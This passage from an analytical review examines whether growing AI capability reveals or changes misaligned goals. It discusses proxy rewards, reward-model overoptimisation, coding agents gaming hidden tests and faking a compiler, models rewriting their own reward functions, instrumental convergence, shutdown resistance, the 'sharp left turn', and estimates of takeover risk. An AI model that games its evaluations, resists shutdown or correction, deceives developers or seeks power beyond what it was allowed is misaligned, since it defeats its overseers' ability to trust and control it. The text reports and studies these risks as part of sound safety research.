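The researchers chose the proxies in order to study bad ones, so five in nine is not an estimate of how common the problem is. Four of the proxies did no damage. One of these, in an Atari game, rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which kept it alive.

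The glucose task also suggests that whether greater ability exposes a wrong goal can depend on whose intentions count. The proxy measured a patient's health risk, and the larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the true goal to be keeping costs low for a patient without much money. A doctor might well have called the proxy the true goal and praised the larger networks.

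### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models often can't write down a reward, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold standard.

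*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises how the true score changes as training moves the language model further from its starting point. The score first rises, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then falls. Later researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

The curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments were smooth, unlike the abrupt shifts on the highway, and the coefficients that describe them changed predictably with the size of the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also compares language models of different sizes and reports that larger ones did better overall and gained less from the extra training, but over-optimised by very similar amounts. More optimisation hurt, but it didn't hurt more capable models more, so even the early evidence doesn't support the general claim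 that smarter systems exploit their goals more.

### Reward hacking in recent models

These experiments are several years old. Researchers have since studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, in far more capable models. Their results are mixed.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not tests that combined those features as real users would. A program that met the written specification would pass both sets, so Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

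Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but even the strongest models did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models and grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Giving agents more steps did not reliably shrink the gaps. In several settings the worst gaps widened, since a longer search gives an agent more chances to find a program that passes the visible tests for the wrong reasons.

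Some of this gap may come from lack of skill. An agent that honestly tries to make its features work together and fails would show the same gap as one that games the tests. Lack of skill would also explain why stronger models do better, but not why one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts exploits by agents that use software tools. Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of its tasks, while GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5% and exploited the set-up 0.9% of the time. High ability and low exploitation can evidently go together, at least on these tasks. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially in harder versions.

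*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) is closer to Pan and colleagues' account. In its coding environment, hacking appeared only above a certain scale, and only in models that could also describe, when asked directly, how the evaluator worked. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on describing the evaluator than the versions they came from, with Llama 3 rising from 0.65 to 0.82. But safety training could partly keep models from acting on this knowledge, so here too a model can know how to exploit a test without doing it.

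The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this in fewer than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining on the earlier tasks nor training the models to be harmless eliminated the behavior. The review concludes that models clearly can behave this way, but that whether they would under natural conditions remains an open question.

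Recent evidence suggests that greater ability helps a system both find exploits and understand what people wanted. Developers can also train against the exploits they know about. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model, the task and the training. A capability surprise alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a proxy is about to fail, though it does mean that nobody has tested the proxy on the new options.

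### Two ways to foresee a goal

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "foresaw the goal". Developers might mean that they could describe the goal in words. The programmers in Arbital's example knew they were training for smiles, and Pan and colleagues knew they had rewarded average speed. On this reading, an unexpected ability can be enough for a disaster, because the developers describe the goal correctly and fail to foresee only that the system can stretch faces with steel fingers. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people. Someone who learns to hack into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider doing it, though they may have wanted money just as much before.

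Developers might instead mean that they knew the system's full ranking of outcomes, including outcomes it could not yet bring about. Suppose the programmers in Arbital's example had known that their AI ranked a galaxy of molecular smiley faces above a planet of happy people. They would have been surprised when it discovered nanotechnology, but not when it used nanotechnology to make the smiley faces. And if the ranking they knew was the intended one, an unexpected ability could not by itself lead to a misalignment catastrophe, because the system would not prefer the smiley faces.

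The sufficiency claim is therefore true if foreseeing a goal means knowing the ranking, and false if it means knowing the description. The ranking reading fits better with the idea that a system's choices reveal its goal. A description such as "produce smiles" fits the AI that does its work well and the AI that hands out heroin equally well, so it can hardly be a full account of either one's goal.

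But the ranking reading risks making the thesis true by definition. Nobody knows the full ranking of any large model, so every harmful choice would count as a goal surprise. Arbital's side could agree that every context disaster involves an unforeseen ranking and add that developers should assume their model has one. The two sides would then disagree about how likely the ranking is to go badly wrong among the new options.

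In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, gives reasons to think the risk may be moderate. She points out that people's values also differ from one another, so some amount of difference must be tolerable. To show that a catastrophe is likely, one has to argue that alignment won't be close enough, not just that it will be imperfect, and nobody knows how close is enough. She observes that image models learned what human faces look like without leaving out the noses, and suggests that AI might learn human values about as well. She also mentions that this could fail badly if training accidentally produced a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal.

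The comparison with faces is less reassuring than it looks, because a face generator produces typical faces. A system that searched all possible images for the one its face detector scored highest might find something no human would recognise as a face. Context disasters come from this kind of search. Grace makes a better argument in the same essay: useful systems may not search like this. A household robot could work from a large collection of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house without looking for strange new ways to do so. For such a system, a new ability would matter only if one of its reflexes happened to use it.

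Even without knowing a system's full ranking, an engineer who finds an unexpected ability can list the options it opens up and check how the system ranks those. At the electricity company, she could give the billing model test accounts with empty houses and unresolved complaints, and see when it schedules the calls. Passing wouldn't rule out a treacherous turn, but she would learn much more from it than from the description "it tries to close complaints".

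### Foreseen, unwanted and deployed anyway

The claim that a catastrophe of this kind requires a goal surprise may fail when developers foresee the unwanted behaviour and deploy the system anyway. Carlsmith credits Grace with emphasising such cases, and admits that calling the behaviour unintended "isn't particularly principled".

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes how this could happen. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans strategy and will make the difference between his business thriving and struggling. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years and use that control to keep many 21st-century businesses nominally successful. Bob probably buys one without hesitating, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when their owners think climate change will be a catastrophe.

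Grace asks whether the resulting lost future would be misuse, misalignment or an accident, and finds that each label fits part of it. The AI systems' values shape the future, but they have that influence because people like Bob knowingly choose them. The technology's makers or legislators may have let Bob make the decision by accident.

Bob's case is a counterexample to the necessity claim if he is right about what the systems want. The legislators may have been surprised, but their mistake was about how buyers would behave, and they could have made it while knowing everything about the systems' goals. The case does depend on the mismatch, because if the systems had wanted the future that people in general wanted, Bob's purchase would have harmed nobody.

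Surprise mostly explains why people deploy a system that they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory or redesigned. Carlsmith notes that if designers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect them to have trouble selling the robots, rather than expect the robots to kill a lot of cats. A system with an obviously bad goal is no use to anyone, so the dangerous systems are those that look good in testing. Developers may misjudge a system because they didn't test it enough, because the world differs from the test, or because the system deceives them.

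But Carlsmith also lists reasons to deploy a system despite knowing the risk, including rivalry, short-term profit, and the makers' belief that they can contain the damage. He thinks that in especially bad cases, some people may knowingly accept a real but probably not overwhelming chance of their own death. Better foresight would prevent many disasters that begin with a mistaken belief, but not those in which people deploy a system knowing the risk.

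### Was the goal wrong before it did any harm?

Arbital's story suggests that the smile-producing AI was already misaligned when all it could do was its job, since the same goal did the damage later. Yudkowsky proposes a demanding test along these lines. An advanced AI should remain safe even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose.

Carlsmith doesn't use this test because he doubts it is well defined. He sees no single answer to what an "omnipotent version of my mom's dog" would do. He calls a system fully aligned if its objectives would not make it misbehave on any physically possible input, given the abilities it actually has. If it would misbehave only after its designers had made it more capable, he treats that as a separate problem, though one they should worry about when improving a system.

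Whether an AI was aligned before it gained a new ability therefore depends on where the ability came from. Information that reaches a system through its intended channels counts as an input. The smile-producing AI got the idea of heroin from reading Wikipedia, so if its programmers meant it to read Wikipedia, it was never fully aligned. If it had instead thought of heroin after they gave it a larger network, the earlier version could still have been aligned under Carlsmith's definition.

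The same goes for the billing model. The engineer discovered an ability the model already had, so if it would use meter readings to let complaints lapse, it was misaligned at launch, even if no complaint had lapsed yet. If the company had instead added that ability in a later upgrade, the original model could have counted as fully aligned while having the same goal. This is odd if misalignment is a mismatch between objectives, because the mismatch was there before the upgrade. Carlsmith's definition is about behaviour, and he offers it for judging the system that people are about to deploy. A company that plans to keep upgrading its model also needs to know about the mismatch.

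## Whether great ability makes an ordinary goal dangerous

The smile-producing AI went wrong because "produce smiles" was a poor stand-in for what its programmers wanted. According to an older argument that doesn't depend on such a mistake, almost every goal, however harmless, gives a system reasons to gather power, and a system able to gather enough will do so at people's expense. If that is right, an engineer who finds that her model could take over the electricity grid has reason to fear it, whatever its goal.

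### A chess robot that won't let anyone switch it off

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, warned against assuming that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He argued that a chess-playing robot, unless its designers take special precautions, will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without any dislike of people, because it can't play chess while it is off and would probably play better with more computers.

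Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then work toward something else. Bostrom thinks this reason is in a sense more basic for software, since a program can accept the loss of one copy of itself as long as another copy continues to pursue the same goal. He allows exceptions. An agent that others can inspect might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that they will agree to deal with it.

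Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Ability matters because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise these reasons and act on them. Bostrom concludes that we may be able to predict some of what a superintelligent system would do even if we know almost nothing about its final goals. Any chess program would fail to win if it were switched off mid-game, but only a highly intelligent one could work out that this is a reason to avoid being switched off.

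Carlsmith describes a similar, small-scale result from an experiment. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. Carlsmith adds that it is unclear how much planning these agents did, and that the researchers were not trying to discourage them from taking control of the objects.

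The means on the usual list are not equally well supported. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that proves theorems and could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers. But they also report Salib's argument that a system might avoid improving itself because it may be unable to control its improved successor's goals. None of these means is much help to a system whose goal is to do nothing.

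### From useful power to total power

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument runs together three claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them as follows:

- **Goal Realization:** there are things, such as power, that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
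- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition states Goal Realization and treats Goal Pursuit as following from it. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he occasionally bends these scruples, but says he would not abandon them even for a great deal of money.

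So an agent that would find power useful will pursue it only if doing so doesn't sacrifice too much of anything else it values. Omohundro's robot meets this condition because it values only chess. The billing model might also do its job better with more money to pay for more computing. If it had the intended ranking, it would ask the company for a bigger budget and accept the answer.

The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a stronger premise because it depends on how far the agent would go. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a mild way of pursuing money. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people don't want to rule the world, not just because they expect to fail. An agent that seeks total power must therefore care more about the gain to its goal than about what it would destroy.

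*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which a superintelligent agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. Roughly, the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain it when the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere. People living in such a region would be in danger, but the model assumes the agent is indifferent to them without explaining why.

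### Green tea

Thorstad doesn't deny that developers will build misaligned systems. He points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, and he asks what kind of misalignment would lead to catastrophe. He suggests two kinds. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent considers some form of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity.

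The tea enthusiast has neither problem. It might recommend tea too often, but it still regards human disempowerment as terrible, and a little more tea would not make up for that. Anyone who argues that ordinary imperfection leads to catastrophe has to explain why training would produce one of the two extreme kinds.

Thorstad's definition of rapid swamping gives ability a larger role than his example suggests, because whether a goal meets it depends on how much of the goal the agent can achieve. Suppose a system has the intended ranking, except that it adds one point for each cup of green tea that anyone drinks, and that it values disempowering humanity at minus one quadrillion points (−10¹⁵). If it could make 10 billion people drink 20 cups a day, it would gain about 73 trillion points a year, so the gain from seizing power would outweigh the loss after about 14 years. A system that could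 keep power for only a year would have no reason to seize it. An engineer who discovered that the system could keep power for a century would have found an ability that made its preference for tea dangerous.

This holds only if the points add up without limit. If tea could never contribute more than a trillion points, no amount of ability would give the system a reason to take over. People's enthusiasms usually work this way, since the twentieth cup of the day is worth much less than the first. Whether a trained system's goals have such limits depends on how it ranks outcomes, which the engineer's discovery doesn't show.

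Thorstad accepts that the problems usually cited as reasons to expect serious misalignment do occur, including flawed rewards, goal misgeneralization and the difficulty of detecting bad goals. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks no known example of misgeneralization comes close to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge to make such mistakes less often. Mishra and colleagues' language models only partly support this expectation, because size alone did not keep them from learning to pick the first answer.

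### Carlsmith's narrower claim

Carlsmith avoids much of this criticism because his version of instrumental convergence is conditional. He argues that if a system with the planning ability and strategic awareness he describes sometimes misbehaves because it is planning towards a faulty objective, we should expect by default that it would also seek power in unintended ways on some inputs. His reason is that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, and such a system could recognise this. He doesn't claim this about a system with sound objectives. In a footnote he allows that it would have incentives to seek power too, but says its objectives "can encode what sorts of power-seeking are OK".

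The footnote is consistent with the option-set proof. If a system ranks outcomes as its developers would, then learning how to seize the grid adds an option that it ranks near the bottom. The same is true of learning how to resist being switched off, provided that the developers want it to stop when told and its ranking reflects this. If they wanted obedience but training didn't instill it, the system's objective is faulty, and a strong system might disobey.

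As he first describes it, his faulty grid system neglects one of two towns in certain storms but doesn't seek power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying the favoured town, or resisted people who tried to take it off the grid.

Carlsmith can imagine two ways the system could keep its faulty objective without doing either. The first is that it never considers plans that involve seeking power. Training might produce this habit, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe. But he thinks it would be a "delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking plans that would work according to its own model of the world. He compares this to how rarely people consider murder. In most circumstances murder would not serve their aims, and he expects people to consider it more often where it would. The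 second possibility is that the system considers such plans but gives them very low scores. How easily developers could build that in seems to him closely related to how easily they could give the system sound objectives in general.

Some critics object that many people do not seek much power, so planning ability can't be the problem. Carlsmith answers that whether people seek power depends on how much effort it takes. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. As a system becomes more capable, many kinds of power become as easy to get as the cheque.

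Thorstad imagines a bank robbery he could get away with, so the money is also easy to get in his example, but his scruples stop him. Picking up a cheque, as in Carlsmith's example, doesn't require harming anyone. Taking control from humanity is more like the robbery, so Carlsmith's example shows that a capable system would want power but not that it would be willing to take it from people who object. Carlsmith does add that human power-seeking is plenty dangerous even when ethics and laws restrain it. Bales and colleagues likewise observe that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without their intelligence leading them to reconsider.

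Whether the chess robot's takeover would involve a goal surprise depends on what its developers knew. They expected it to want to play chess, and it does. But if they were surprised that it ranked a few more games above human freedom, that is a surprise about its goal. If they had read Omohundro and believed him, they might have expected this. They would then be in the same position as Bob, who buys a strategy system while suspecting where it will lead, and the necessity claim would fail for the same reason.

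### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action that takes it to another state, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They define the power an agent has in state s as

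Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could earn from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

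Suppose a robot in a corridor can either press a button that switches it off forever or go through a one-way door into a room, where it can stay at either of two spots for as long as it likes. The reward for each state, including being off, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the robot is off, it earns the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. In the room, it can settle at the spot with the higher reward. The higher of two such numbers averages 2/3, so its power there is 2/3. With ten spots, it would be 10/11.

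These figures depend on how likely each reward is, so Turner and colleagues instead compare the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to off, A and B in six ways. A robot that cares about its long-run average reward prefers to be off in the two cases where off gets the 3, and prefers the room in the other four. Whatever the three rewards are, the room is best in at least half of the cases, because swapping the rewards of off and A turns any assignment in which being off is best into one in which the room is best.

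Turner and colleagues prove this for every environment in which being off is one inescapable state and the agent could instead stay permanently in some other state. In their example of the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends the game in a single final state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive. The follow-up *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the result, raising the guaranteed share of assignments that favour avoiding shutdown in the original paper's small example from half to three-quarters. In Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

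How much the agent values future reward also matters. If the robot in the corridor valued only the reward at the next step, it would compare one unknown reward with another and be equally likely to choose the button or the door. A billing model whose goal covers only the current phone call has little reason to avoid being shut off tomorrow.

Power in this formal sense can be harmless. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent moving through a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. They also construct an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

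The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has studied what can be predicted about agents whose desires are chosen at random. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that only a few means are convergent, such as preserving options, keeping one's present goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

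### Counting reward functions and training systems

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that it counts reward functions, which tells us little about which one a system will have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible person who would rather rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange his values so that he prefers a crime, but it hardly changes the chance that he commits one.

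He makes a similar point with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose the developers replace the single off state with a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep, and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go to Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. If a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, the number of states is weak evidence of what agents want, and so gives us little reason to expect them to avoid shutdown.

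Turner and colleagues note that some reward functions may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. The theorem is therefore most worrying if training produces goals more or less at random. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about how random the process is, and the theorem can't settle that. Bales and colleagues suggest that defenders of the power-seeking argument should pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have. They give critics the same advice, citing Gallow's assumption of random desires.

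The theorem also concerns optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. They still expect their main conclusions to hold, because the field aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes the theorem, extends the theory to learned policies in a later chapter.

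But a trained system may not be pursuing its reward. In CoinRun, anyone who predicted the agent's behaviour from the optimal policy for its reward would have wrongly expected it to fetch the coin wherever it was. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad similarly distinguishes the function a system is trained on from whatever it learns to optimise internally. This weakens the theorem as a prediction, but it should not reassure developers, because the reward they choose does not guarantee the goal the system learns.

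### What a chatbot's refusal is worth

Thorstad supports his optimism about language models with a test. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. He also asked about collecting keys without opening chests, the mistake made by Langosco and colleagues' agent, and GPT-4o explained why this would be a bad strategy.

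These answers are evidence that the model understands what people want, but only weak evidence of how a similar model would act with access to laboratories and a deadline. GPT-4o had nothing to gain from the harmful plan, since it was only answering a question. A system with a bad goal and some understanding of its situation would also refuse, because refusing would earn trust that it could exploit later.

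Understanding a task also doesn't ensure that a model acts accordingly. Some of Mishra and colleagues' models worked out the right answer and then picked another, and Zhao and colleagues' agent that faked a compiler had the full specification.

Claude Opus 4.5's results in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* support Thorstad, since they show that a capable agent can also behave well. These studies measure cheating on tests, which is very different from seizing power. They show that an agent's conduct has to be tested separately from its answers, but not how often an agent with a strong reason to seek power would do so.

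Thorstad's other argument does not depend on GPT-4o. In the 2024 paper he complains that many accounts describe a wise fool, a system clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to appreciate the reasons not to. Defenders can answer with Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A con man understands honesty very well, and his understanding helps him cheat. Thorstad accepts that a superintelligent system might understand that disempowering humanity is wrong and not be moved by it, but insists that defenders must argue for this rather than assume it. That argument would have to be about what training makes a system care about, and evidence of the system's ability would not show that.

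Defenders have a better reply to the demand that they show agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems' power-seeking, and he notes that no single system's behaviour need be catastrophic. Bales and colleagues add that copying software is cheap, so there could soon be very many capable systems. Suppose a million trading systems each quietly acquire a little more influence than their owners intended. None of them aims to rule the world or would go nearly as far as robbing a bank, but together they might leave people with little control over the economy.

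People might also give up control willingly. Bales and colleagues mention that armies could hand their drones over to AI. The system would then have power without having sought it, and what it did next would depend on its goals.

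## Whether growing ability changes what a system wants

In the examples so far, a system's goal stayed the same while its abilities grew. But if goals can change as abilities grow, an engineer who finds her model can do more than she thought also has to doubt what she learned about its goal.

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, claims that more capable systems might cause more harm when they are misaligned, and that developers should expect such systems to be harder to align. Only the second claim concerns what systems want, because the harm could grow while the goal stays the same.

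### Why risk rises with ability

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, which Ryan Greenblatt published on the AI safety group's blog in April 2025, gives three mechanisms:

1. More capable systems are more likely to be what Greenblatt calls egregiously misaligned. Such a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them, and they neither notice this nor train it away.
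2. People use more capable systems more, give them more freedom to act and check less of their work.
3. More capable systems are better at gaining power and causing harm. They could quietly sabotage safety research, escape their developers' control or, at the extreme, take over the world.

Wider use and greater power would raise the risk even if no system's goals changed. Only the rising chance of misalignment concerns goals, and Greenblatt's reasons for expecting it depend a lot on how systems gain the extra ability. He expects future systems to do more reasoning that people can't read, perhaps because they will pass on internal numerical states instead of written notes. He also expects more ability to come from long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains a system on tasks that take many steps, and he thinks this makes misalignment more likely.

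Greenblatt guesses that a system that made AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. His guess rises to about 5% for a system that made research ten times as fast, and to 25% for one just able to automate it fully. These figures assume that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, though some of what it does for other reasons still helps. He calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems.

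Suppose a company believes that its system triples the speed of its research, then discovers that the real figure is tenfold. By Greenblatt's guesses, the company is running twenty times the risk it thought it was, even though nobody has yet looked at the system's goals. This example is a good starting point for arguing that a capability surprise is reason enough to worry about misalignment.

It is unclear how much of the twentyfold increase in risk comes from a change in goals. If nothing in the comparison is worse than a takeover, the chance of egregious misalignment must be at least as high as the risk, so at least 25% for a system that fully automates research. It could be higher, depending on how much damage a misaligned system does on average. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 10% for the system that triples research speed and 50% for the one that automates it. The average damage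 a misaligned system does would then have to rise from 2.5% of a takeover to 50%. In this made-up example, the chance of a bad goal grows fivefold and the damage grows twentyfold.

Greenblatt's expectations are consistent with this. He thinks egregious misalignment will probably become plausible, meaning more than 5% likely, well before the overall risk of a takeover reaches 3%. He is less sure of this if people can still read most of the systems' reasoning, because misalignment might then become plausible only once the systems are already very capable.

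The mechanisms also affect one another. One reader commented that less capable systems are easier to align because people can oversee them fairly well during training, and that systematic flaws in this oversight lead to misaligned AI. If the billing model's trainers can no longer tell a solved complaint from one the customer has merely stopped pursuing, they will reward both, and training will tend to favor whichever is easier to produce.

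### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares makes a much stronger claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work well far outside the situations it trained in, but its alignment will not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". In Mikulik's two-dimensional picture of robustness, the system would suddenly become robust in ability and turn out not to be robust in alignment.

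His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more copies of their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough. When humans became able to reason about genes, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Soares describes a fictional company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals that the staff describe in English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, they don't strip-mine in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities jump. The training that taught it to reason accurately still works, but the training that taught it to accept being shut down no longer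 does.

Soares thinks the difference is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all push a system towards general competence, while nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goal its developers intended. A courier who has worked in fifty cities becomes good at reading maps wherever the parcels are going. Soares calls the goal a "free parameter" of competence. He adds that competence works against the developers' patches, because a good reasoner will see that being shut down gets in the way of most things it might want.

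It isn't clear that anything in this account changes what a system wants. Soares writes that the leap in capabilities reveals that the system's alignment was shallow, but also that it is liable to break alignment properties the system already had. The evolutionary analogy supports the first claim, that the flaw was there all along, because people's taste for food and sex stayed much the same while their options changed. The shutdown example is closer to a real change in what the system wants, because a system that used to accept shutdown out of trained habit now weighs that habit against its other aims and drops it.

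One reply Soares reports is that larger organisations will have slightly weaker systems first, which will stop any one system from taking control of the future. He answers that humans, the one example we have, sharply outperformed other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity once they had machines. His critics then say that natural selection wasn't a very intelligent designer, or that culture made the difference and AI won't find anything comparable that we lack. Soares leaves the argument there. The exchange mainly concerns how suddenly the ability would arrive, and therefore how much time developers would have to notice a bad goal.

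The reply most relevant to goals is that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust the training. Soares grants that this gives them a better chance, but doesn't think current proposals are good enough. The analogy seems weakest here, because developers can describe the intended goal to a language model from early in its training and correct the model as it learns, whereas natural selection had no way to tell an ape what it was selecting for.

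*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. One reason is that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, so a system might know what people would hate long before it could do it. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

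Soares also anticipates the charge that nothing could prove him wrong. He won't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. He argues that chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimp more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, though he can't say exactly which thresholds. He admits it is inconvenient that sceptics will probably see little new evidence before it is too late.

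### Goals that come with skill

Carlsmith's argument depends on systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do. Developers might build these abilities deliberately, but the abilities might also arise as a side effect of training a system to do difficult work. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, explains why that might happen.

Barnett and Gillen consider tasks on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can write down the steps in advance, so people have to specify the task by its outcome. Unpredicted obstacles will also come up. A system could try to store a response to every possible obstacle, but this would take an enormous amount of computing, and the system would still get stuck on new kinds of obstacle. Storing the outcome and working out a way around each obstacle as it appears takes much less computing.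 A system that can do such work will therefore behave roughly as if it were pursuing an outcome.

If this is right, a system can acquire something that works like a goal because it became good at hard tasks. Grace's household robot tidies by reflex, so it has no plan that could go wrong, but a later version that plans the whole day does have one. Its developers might be surprised to find that it can plan, but they would learn from this capability surprise only that the robot can now pursue a distant goal. That goal could be a tidy house or one that merely looks tidy to the owner.

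Hägele and colleagues doubt that goal pursuit arises so easily. They describe a language model as a system that moves from one state to the next as it produces text, and point out that developers have to train it to act as an optimiser. They add that only a vanishingly small share of all possible systems of this kind optimise a fixed goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers with a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5, which argues that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet training finds those anyway. The rebuttal seems right about the counting argument. Hägele and colleagues' more modest point, that developers have to work to make a system pursue goals reliably, is compatible with Barnett and Gillen's, since AI companies are doing that work.

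Barnett and Gillen need a further step to get from having a goal to having the wrong one. Developers train systems by rewarding and correcting what they do, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. The report describes several ways for the difference to come out later:

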